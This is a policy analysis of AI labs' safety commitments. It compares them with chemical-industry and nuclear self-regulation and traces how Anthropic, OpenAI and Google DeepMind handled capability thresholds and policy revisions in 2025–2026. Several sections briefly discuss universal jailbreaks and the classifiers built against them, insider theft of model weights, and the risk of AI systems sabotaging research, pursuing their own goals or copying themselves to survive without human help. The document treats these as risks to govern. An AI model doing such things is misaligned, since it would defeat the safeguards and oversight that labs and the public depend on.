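The programme's design helps to explain why. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. One code required continuing reductions in waste, for example, but each company set its own target, and King and Lenox noted that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent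 offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox describe two ways such a programme can go wrong. Poor performers may join to disguise their records (adverse selection), and members may adopt the code on paper but avoid the expensive work (a form of moral hazard). Either way, the programme can hide poor performance. Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once every company has adopted the same code, outsiders can't tell which ones are careful.

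Other scholars had expected informal pressure to be enough. Executives might be embarrassed in front of their peers, employees might absorb new values, and companies might learn cheaper ways to cut pollution. These mechanisms are plausible, and the association's thousands of meetings a year could have supported them, but the study is evidence that they were too weak on their own.

An industry representative later said that the programme had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and now required members to have a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King reported in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that these changes seemed to have helped, and that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste. He also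 found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears about the industry. If a programme reassures the public before companies change what they do, it removes some of the reputational pressure on them to change.

### Inspectors for nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to oversee safety at their own plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes an extraordinary transformation in nuclear safety after the accident and credits the industry's self-regulation with surprising success. His title echoes a speech by a utility chief executive of the time. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) also quotes the speech: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Because electricity can come from other sources,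 another serious accident could have led the public to demand the closure of every nuclear plant.

INPO had four things that Responsible Care originally lacked. The first was inspectors, so a utility could not satisfy INPO just by reporting on itself. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, an article from the time of INPO's founding, describes an $11 million annual budget and plans to inspect each participating plant every year.

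INPO also put pressure on company leaders. A nuclear executive who had watched INPO for many years said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that chief executives had to answer to their peers for their decisions and results. The chemical association relied on embarrassment too, but INPO's members had inspectors' findings to discuss.

Insurers gave plants a financial reason to act on INPO's inspections. INPO's founders planned to make eligibility for insurance depend on following its recommendations. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, in effect made the plants insure one another, so each utility had a direct financial interest in how safely the others operated.

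INPO could also turn to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely went to the commission, but a utility that ignored INPO's inspectors had reason to fear that it would.

Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor in the industry's improvement. They found no major accident at an American nuclear plant in the three decades after Three Mile Island. The plants produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s, before INPO existed, and almost 91 percent in 2010. INPO's exact contribution is hard to isolate because the regulator was also at work throughout. Well-run plants also break down less and sell more electricity, so some of what INPO asked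 for probably paid for itself. INPO is good evidence that an industry can enforce demanding standards on its members, but weaker evidence that it could make them accept large and lasting losses.

### How far the comparison reaches

In a presentation on INPO, Ellis listed several reasons why other industries might struggle to copy the organization. A single accident had changed the whole nuclear industry. Utilities served separate regions and competed little. They used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to keep from one another. Leading AI labs, however, compete for the same customers and researchers and guard the methods that give them an advantage, so an inspector from a rival lab would learn commercially valuable information.

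AI labs may also gain more from taking risks than nuclear plant owners did. Taylor and Wolak point out that government agencies regulated nuclear plants' revenues, which limited what an owner could gain by cutting corners. A lab that skips a delay might gain a lead over the whole industry. If a rival has a disaster, the lab may win the rival's customers, whereas a nuclear utility would have had to help pay for the damage.

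The small number of labs gives them one advantage over the chemical companies. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value a shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share. Their example is DuPont, which was so large that it had reason to protect the chemical industry's reputation even if smaller companies did nothing. A leading AI lab might likewise accept some disadvantage to prevent an accident that would turn the public against AI. But a lab that pauses might lose its lead, whereas DuPont did not risk losing its position to a smaller company by joining Responsible Care.

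The safety frameworks of 2023 to 2025 look more like the original Responsible Care than like INPO. Each company wrote its own thresholds, judged its own compliance and could revise the document. The chemical programme's later history suggests that outside verification can improve such a scheme, but the nuclear utilities accepted inspection because they believed one accident could close them all. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where one firm's failure does less damage to the rest because people believe the economy cannot do without banks. If governments and customers come to see AI as equally indispensable, the labs will have less reason to police one another.

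## What did labs do when their first thresholds were reached in 2025?

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced the first real tests of their capability thresholds, and none concluded that a model had definitely crossed one. Anthropic and OpenAI each said they could not be sure, and added the corresponding safeguards anyway. Google DeepMind found that a model had come close enough to one of its thresholds to trigger an early warning.

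### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect. To assess a model against the CBRN-3 threshold, the company compared what people with basic scientific training, funding and up to a year could achieve with the model's help to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It did not publish its list of the specific abilities that worried it, so outsiders could not apply the threshold themselves.

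Anthropic had started preparing after its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was sufficiently far below the threshold but had improved on some tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not the tests required them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently from any model they had tried. According to Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. A smaller model, Claude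 Sonnet 4, improved less, and Anthropic released it under the ASL-2 standard.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are language models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and block any that are dangerous. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. It designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past all of a model's protections. A weapons project would need many answers over a long period, so Anthropic worried less about single facts such as the formula for sarin. It also offered rewards to people who reported jailbreaks, and it planned to fix those jailbreaks within days or weeks.

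Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees now needed a second person's approval to access the model's weights. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are very large, a strict enough limit would slow a thief's copying and give security staff time to notice.

Anthropic gave only rough figures for the cost of these measures. It expected the classifiers to add "moderate" computing costs, and 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had forecast. The classifiers would also block some legitimate questions. These figures come from the company itself and leave out any lost revenue or delay. But they fit the argument that a threshold can change a company's spending before a model reaches it, since Anthropic began the work while its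 best model was still below the threshold. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to protect its weights, so it would probably have done some of this spending anyway.

*Activating ASL3 Protections*, which Anthropic published with the launch, described the decision as erring on the side of caution and said the company might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The decision was less voluntary than this suggests, because Anthropic's policy required the safeguards once the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. The credit belongs partly to how Anthropic had written the rule, which put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe.

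### A footnote about insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May, differed from Version 2.1 mainly in a footnote about employees who might steal the model weights. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force since 31 March, the ASL-3 security standard would "mitigate most insider risk" and did not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to every insider who had access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, so the standard still covered only employees without such access.

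Anthropic reasoned that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees would be capable of theft. The same standard applied to models that could replace an entry-level researcher, but there the company worried about a model sabotaging its work from the inside, which does not require anyone to steal it.

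The first reason is partly persuasive, because anyone can copy a jailbreak once it is public. But Anthropic also wrote in its activation report that stolen weights would give an attacker the persistent, unrestricted access that its main threat required. It did not say how many employees the exclusion covered or which systems count as processing weights. If most researchers work with such systems, the exclusion could cover much of the technical staff. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outside attackers, whom the standard still had to stop. Criminals often break into companies by taking over an employee's device or account, and Anthropic put employee devices first on its list of attack routes. The requirement for a second person's approval helps against both employees and outside attackers, so Anthropic had not left the weights unprotected from its researchers.

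The second reason is weaker. A model that could do a researcher's job would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign government, and the ASL-3 security standard would remain the minimum until models could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

The timing suggests that Anthropic's security may not have met the old standard, and that the company changed the standard so it could launch on time. If so, it had other options under its policy, such as moving the weights to an isolated network until it had better controls, but these could have slowed its researchers. The innocent explanation is that Anthropic first read its footnote closely when it had to certify compliance, saw that it had promised more than the threat required, and corrected the wording. Anthropic published the change and its reasons before the launch, as its policy required, and called it a "minor revision" on its website. The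 public evidence does not settle which explanation is right, but an outside audit against the old wording would have.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped an older promise that also applied to its next model. In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) had promised that before training any ASL-3 model, it would define ASL-4 and write tests to warn of ASL-4 abilities. Without such tests, a lab could train a model with those abilities and only find out afterwards.

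Version 2.1, in March 2025, did half of this by including the CBRN-4 threshold, which a model would reach if it enabled a team with the skills of newly qualified biology PhDs to approximate a world-class state weapons programme. But in the policy's change log, Anthropic said it would no longer commit to writing the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its reason was that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's website described "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise, but not that Anthropic had dropped the old one.

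When Lovely asked about this on the day of the launch, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined the safety levels as sets of safeguards. The company later added that its current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the warning tests. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that its board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

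Anthropic probably did not break the promise in the literal sense. It withdrew the promise 52 days before launching Opus 4, the first model to which it might have applied, and it had not decided that Opus 4 really was an ASL-3 model. But training could have begun while the promise was still in force, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was required to meet it then. In any case, anyone who had relied on the 2023 wording did not get what it described.

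The innocent explanation has some merit here too. A model may be very good at biology and poor at AI research, so a single fourth level covering both could be artificial. That is a good reason to write separate tests for each ability, but a weaker reason to drop the deadline.

### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the system as High in biology, the grade that required safeguards before release. One filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI could also suspend the accounts of people who kept trying to get dangerous answers.

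This was the promised response, and it came before the tests had proved it necessary. OpenAI had also warned in June that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology, so like Anthropic it had started preparing early. It launched the product with the safeguards in place, and any delay they caused was not visible to the public.

The rule OpenAI followed was somewhat looser than its original one. The 2023 framework made release depend on a second score, given with the safeguards in place. By 2025, release instead required the company's leaders to judge the safeguards adequate. The difference may have been small in practice, because the second score would also have involved judgement, but a published score would have given outsiders something specific to dispute.

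### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind sets an early-warning alert level below each Critical Capability Level to give itself time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level but that a successor might reach it within months, and said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. In August 2025 it also reported an early warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a version of the model called Deep Think.

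These responses were in line with the framework. The dispute was about when the public heard of the tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to report on the abilities and risks of its significant new models, and at Seoul in 2024 it promised more openness. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but published its first safety document about three weeks later, and Lovely described it as light on details. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

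Google said that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. A company might reasonably want to wait until a model has stopped changing to finish a document about it, but people could already use this model, and any danger from misuse did not depend on what Google called the release. Neither promise set a deadline, so critics could accuse Google of violating the purpose of its commitments but could not easily point to a date it had missed.

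### Softening a threshold without breaking it

A company under pressure can keep its threshold but change what it requires. The simplest way is to narrow the required safeguard, as Anthropic did with insiders. Anthropic's classifiers were also narrower than the threshold at first. They covered only biological weapons, although the company was considering extending them to some of the other weapons CBRN-3 covers. It may simply have started with the danger it thought greatest. A narrow filter also blocks fewer legitimate questions from chemists and doctors, and a company that blocks too many may come under pressure to switch the filter off.

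Raising or blurring the threshold has a similar effect. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model would have needed ASL-3 safeguards if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more tests and faster preparation but no automatic safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level required ASL-3. For cyberattacks, it set no threshold and promised only continuing assessment, with tests either before or after release. An early threshold is partly a guess, and a company that discovers it guessed too low should be able to correct it. But the company has the strongest motive to decide that a threshold is too low when its models are close to reaching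 it.

In the same revision, Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with an overall argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Such an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a test score. But this approach also led to the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, because the company had to act when it could not make a convincing case that the model was safe enough. Judgement can therefore be stricter than a test if doubt counts against release, but it becomes weaker as the evidence gets harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing a report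 on the risk that its newest model would sabotage its work.

The October 2024 revision also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a lab is learning from experience or weakening its commitments. Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin its policy required. The new policy relaxed both requirements, allowing six months between rounds instead of three and no longer specifying the margin. But the lapses were small, Anthropic had reported them itself, and its reasons for the changes were sensible. The three-month deadline had encouraged rushed tests, and nobody yet knew how to measure the margin reliably.

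Publishing test results late can weaken a threshold even when the rules stay the same. If the results come out weeks after a launch, critics can no longer influence the decision to launch, and customers may already depend on the product. Companies can also shorten the tests. Lovely cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Better automation can speed up testing without making it worse, but experts find some dangerous abilities only after a long time trying to elicit them.

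Internal use can also fall outside the rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework required misuse safeguards for a High biology model before external release. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced intensive red-teaming for internal use with access controls and monitoring. It promised to publish summaries of its tests when it deployed a model, but said it would "likely" share the details with the American government instead if it used a model without a public release. A company has good reasons to treat employees differently, since it knows who they are and can watch what they do. But a lab may gain its greatest advantage from a powerful model by using it for its own research.

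### What the companies were willing to pay

The precautionary decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI are the best evidence from 2025 that thresholds had some influence. Each company could have called its tests inconclusive and released its models with ordinary protections, and no outsider could have proved it wrong. Instead, both accepted some extra costs and some frustrated customers without waiting for proof that their models had crossed a threshold.

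Taking precautions also helped the companies avoid delays. Anthropic noted that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it, and the company was still testing Opus 4 when it launched the model. Requiring an answer first would have delayed the launch. Once the safeguards were ready, adding them was probably less burdensome than waiting.

In terms of the keeping condition, honouring these thresholds cost less than the most that Anthropic and OpenAI would accept, though how much less is unknown. Most of the cost came early, when the companies built the classifiers and security controls, which are cheaper to keep running. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it still promised at least ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The lower running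 cost may help to explain why Anthropic kept this promise in its policy.

Companies will therefore keep a moderately demanding promise, at least when they have time to prepare and can still launch the product. Even then, Anthropic revised its security standard days before it had to comply. If companies are tempted to amend a standard to avoid more expensive access controls, they will be much more tempted when the alternative is to hold back a model for months.

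## What did Anthropic give up in February 2026, and did it break a promise?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would delay only in certain competitive situations. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action". Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case it could make to governments and rivals. Anthropic also thought that American politics had turned against regulation. It chose to rewrite the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

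### How the wording changed

| | Version 1 (September 2023) | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety falls behind | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two competitive situations |
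| Careless rivals | Their dangerous models do "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose such a risk | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Of its advice to the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Publishing amendments | "before they are implemented" | "before any changes take effect" | "prior to or on its effective date" |

The 2023 promise applied whatever other companies did. In a footnote, Anthropic allowed that a model might later need weaker safeguards if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. It ruled out using rivals' models as a reason, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The one exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help to stop it. A competitor that was merely less careful would not have qualified.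 In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

By March 2025, Anthropic had reversed this reasoning, again in a footnote. It might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger. It promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate. The main text still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's change log does not mention the new exception under either October 2024 or March 2025, although it covers smaller matters such as the interval between tests.

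In version 3.0, Anthropic based the whole policy on this reasoning. It argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that a careful company that paused alone might make the world less safe.

The rule for amendments, which required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, changed much less. When it introduced the first policy, Anthropic (2023) called the commitments its "current best guess" and predicted "rapid iteration and course correction". But in the policy, Anthropic said it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or slightly modifying the tests. No version required a notice period, and Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object first.

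### When Anthropic would still delay

Both remaining promises to delay concern what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined these in version 3.0 as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic would delay if it had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, could make a strong safety argument, it would also delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. If a rival adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promised a "significant effort" to match it, but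 not necessarily a delay.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build a highly capable model. If both rivals can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic has to match them or wait. But if either rival cannot, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, even though the danger is greater.

Version 3.0 also moved the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, doubt about a model was a reason for safeguards. Now Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Labs keep their most advanced models and their security secret, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to know whether either situation applied.

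In terms of the keeping condition, Anthropic retained the promise for cases where honouring it would probably require little sacrifice. A company that is far ahead can wait without losing its position, and a company whose rivals are all careful only has to match them. The new promises are therefore easier to believe than the old one, but they restrain Anthropic least when competition is close, which is when it has the strongest reason to cut corners.

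### Its own plans and its advice to others

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its advice to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that access to the model, or theft of its weights, would not make individuals or small teams significantly more dangerous |
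| Helping expert teams to make new weapons of these kinds | Protections of the same strength for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on specific threats | A similar argument covering well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems that have access to sensitive work | Reports on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
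| Automating the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour, and outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI systems themselves |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will follow its own advice to the industry on basic weapons and sabotage. It states no such expectation for the other two abilities. Under its 2025 policy, it expected that a model able to substantially help a state weapons programme would need ASL-4 safeguards, and it promised to describe those safeguards before training or deploying such a model. For the nearest equivalent threshold, it now plans to use protections at least as strong as ASL-3, while advising the industry to adopt something stronger. Because this threshold is separate from the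 one for highly capable models, a model could cross it without triggering either promise to delay.

To show how hard the higher levels would be to meet, Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation. RAND's highest standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. But even for automated research, Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 security, one level lower. Anthropic had also been more optimistic in March 2025, when it described the safeguards in its policy as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards.

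The difficulty may well be real, but under the old policy, being unable to build a safeguard was a reason for Anthropic to wait rather than go ahead without it. The impossibility of building one is therefore an argument that the company should not have made the promise, or should no longer keep it, but does not show that the promise never covered this case.

### Goals, reports and reviewers

Anthropic added several requirements in version 3.0, mostly about disclosure. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, model behaviour, protection against misuse, and public policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments". It may change them, but will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious just because it cannot meet them. It must also report any goals it misses. The roadmap is meant to keep some of the internal pressure that the old thresholds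 created, since safety work often needs help from teams that have commercial deadlines.

On 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects. Up to 26 May, its log of policy changes listed no missed goals. These are early steps, reported by the company itself, and they are much easier than stopping a state from stealing a model's weights.

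Risk Reports are more demanding. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of the risks from all its public models and from any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. It must state how much risk remains after its safeguards, why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry advice, and whether it meets the corresponding standards. A report could show that Anthropic was falling short of its own advice, but that would not by itself require the company to stop.

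The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Trust. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals would pose the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors, how this affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument harder to use quietly than if it were an unwritten excuse.

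Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions so significant that readers could not judge its conclusions. It said in February that its current models did not yet require this review, though it was running trials. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete report and publish their criticisms, but they cannot block a model. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days and does not have to wait for them, but it hopes eventually to receive reviews before the board considers the report. A separate yearly review by an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

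GovAI considers the roadmap and reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. In terms of the keeping condition, they may make outsiders more likely to notice a problem, but they do less to make the consequences of ignoring one more serious.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times, not always in the same direction. Some readers found the February text unclear about whether Anthropic could still pause in situations the text did not cover. On 2 April, in version 3.1, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. It accurately called this a clarification, since any company may pause if it wants to and the new sentence states an intention without adding an obligation.

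On 29 April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and required the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Before this, Anthropic chose the reviewers after consulting the board and the Trust. The change moved part of the decision away from the executives who would face the consequences of a bad review.

In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping expert teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Now a model must be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, in a project that could cause a disaster comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new definition covers smaller disasters but requires more of the model, so it is hard to say whether the threshold rose or fell overall.

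The July revision matters more because it changed the definition of a highly capable model, on which both promises to delay depend. Under version 3.4, a model meets the definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also meets it if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a measure that combines computing power and better methods. If this measure normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years of growth in one, which is 81-fold (9 × 9).

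If AI tools greatly sped up research just as other sources of progress, such as larger computing clusters, began to run out, the overall pace might stay the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Its reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue. This is defensible, but it means a model could transform Anthropic's research without meeting this part of the definition.

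The same revision narrowed employees' access to Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would see the complete reports. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees see them, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. It also agreed to disclose each redaction in the public version. Keeping security weaknesses secret is sensible, but employees were one of the few groups who could have objected to a decision after seeing all the evidence.

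### The accusation and the reply

Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI risk, are among the critics of the February change. They say Anthropic's staff presented the policy as binding and that people relied on it when making decisions. They also argue that a commitment isn't a promise if whoever made it can rewrite it at will.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Others say people made career decisions because of the promise to pause. The critics expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the central condition that it would stop if it could not make a dangerous model safe.

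The main reply came from Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop if-then commitments. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a personal stake in the dispute, though he was giving his own views. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the day of the change, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic could not back out of its commitments, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

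Karnofsky also says he had seen such policies mainly as a step toward regulation. If companies and governments could agree on the conditions for a pause, the law might then impose it on everyone. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment supports this account. In it, he suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a developer outside the scheme was close to building more capable models.

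But Karnofsky's views differ from what Anthropic promised. The company could have published his escape clause in 2023, but instead published a footnote that rejected rivals' behaviour as an excuse. Its promise to budget for a pause also suggests it was prepared to pause alone. Karnofsky claims that the warning about other developers had always been there. This is true of the 2025 policy, but it is true of the first version only if the emergency exception for a rogue state counts as such a warning.

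### Did Anthropic breach the text?

Anthropic probably did not break a promise. It had reserved the power to amend the policy, and there is no public evidence that it bypassed its board or the Trust, or that it had already trained a model for which the old policy required safeguards it lacked.

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 under its general power of amendment, not the 2025 exception for careless rivals. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The choice mattered because the exception applied only if a rival was at or near a threshold without proper safeguards, and it required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation. The power of amendment required only board approval, consultation with the Trust, and publication.

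Outsiders cannot tell how soon the old policy would have forced a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job, though the possibility was hard to rule out. A model that crossed it would have needed only ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The more demanding safeguards belonged to the next levels, which Anthropic had never finished defining.

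### Did it disappoint reasonable expectations?

People who have acted on a promise may fairly expect it to be kept, even if the company had the right to revise it. A restaurant can change its prices whenever it likes, but a customer who has already ordered can expect to pay the price on the menu. Someone who turned down another job in 2024 to join Anthropic because it had promised to pause was in a similar position. Anthropic had gained an employee partly because of the promise, and changing the policy in 2026 could not undo that person's choice.

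The strength of the complaint depends on what people knew when they made their choices. Those who relied on the 2023 policy had been told that changes would be mostly incremental and that other companies' dangerous models were no excuse, so it was reasonable for them to expect Anthropic to pause on its own. People who joined after March 2025 had some warning, but only in a footnote that conflicted with the policy's opening description of itself. If employees were also telling people that the policy bound the company, few of those joining would have had reason to look for the footnote.

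It is unclear how many people this affected. Karnofsky said he thought there was probably some truth in the claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. The conversations Habryka describes were private, so others cannot check them. The published 2023 text is enough to show that the expectation was reasonable, but the critics need those conversations to show that many people acted on it.

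The critics have the better argument here, with one qualification. If a policy that Anthropic could rewrite at will was never a promise, then nobody should have relied on it, and Anthropic could not have broken it. The stronger complaint is that Anthropic encouraged people to treat the policy as a firm commitment, enjoyed their trust, and later used a power to rewrite it that it had disclosed but played down.

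### Did announcing the change early make a difference?

Anthropic changed the policy openly and gave its reasons, which makes the change morally different from a secret breach. It could have left the old text in place and ignored it when a model crossed a threshold. It could also have written ASL-4 standards that were easy to meet, but Anthropic said it rejected that option because it would undermine the policy's spirit. GovAI concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice. Early disclosure also gave employees time to leave or object, and gave lawmakers a clear warning not to count on a voluntary pause.

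They do not restore what people had already given up or make a future model safer. If Anthropic trains a model without the ASL-4 safeguards it would have needed under the old requirement, the risk will be the same whether Anthropic cancelled that requirement a day or a year before.

By amending its commitment early, Anthropic also avoided the heavier penalty for openly breaching it. Critics could not point to a specific broken rule, so they had to argue about what a promise meant and who had relied on it. The timing is consistent with Anthropic wanting to be honest, wanting to avoid that penalty, or both.

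Anthropic can amend its remaining promises to delay in the same way, and less than five months after making them, it changed the definition they depend on. GovAI also worries that other companies will treat the February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without doing enough to make up for it. If they do, Anthropic will find it harder to get strong evidence that its rivals are safe, which one of its promises to delay requires.

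## Are flexible thresholds better than fixed ones?

Anthropic defended its rewrite with arguments that any lab with a safety framework could make. It argued that a fixed threshold may push a company toward the wrong safeguard, give its staff a reason to misread their tests, or make a careful company stop while careless ones carry on. These arguments support different kinds of flexibility, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

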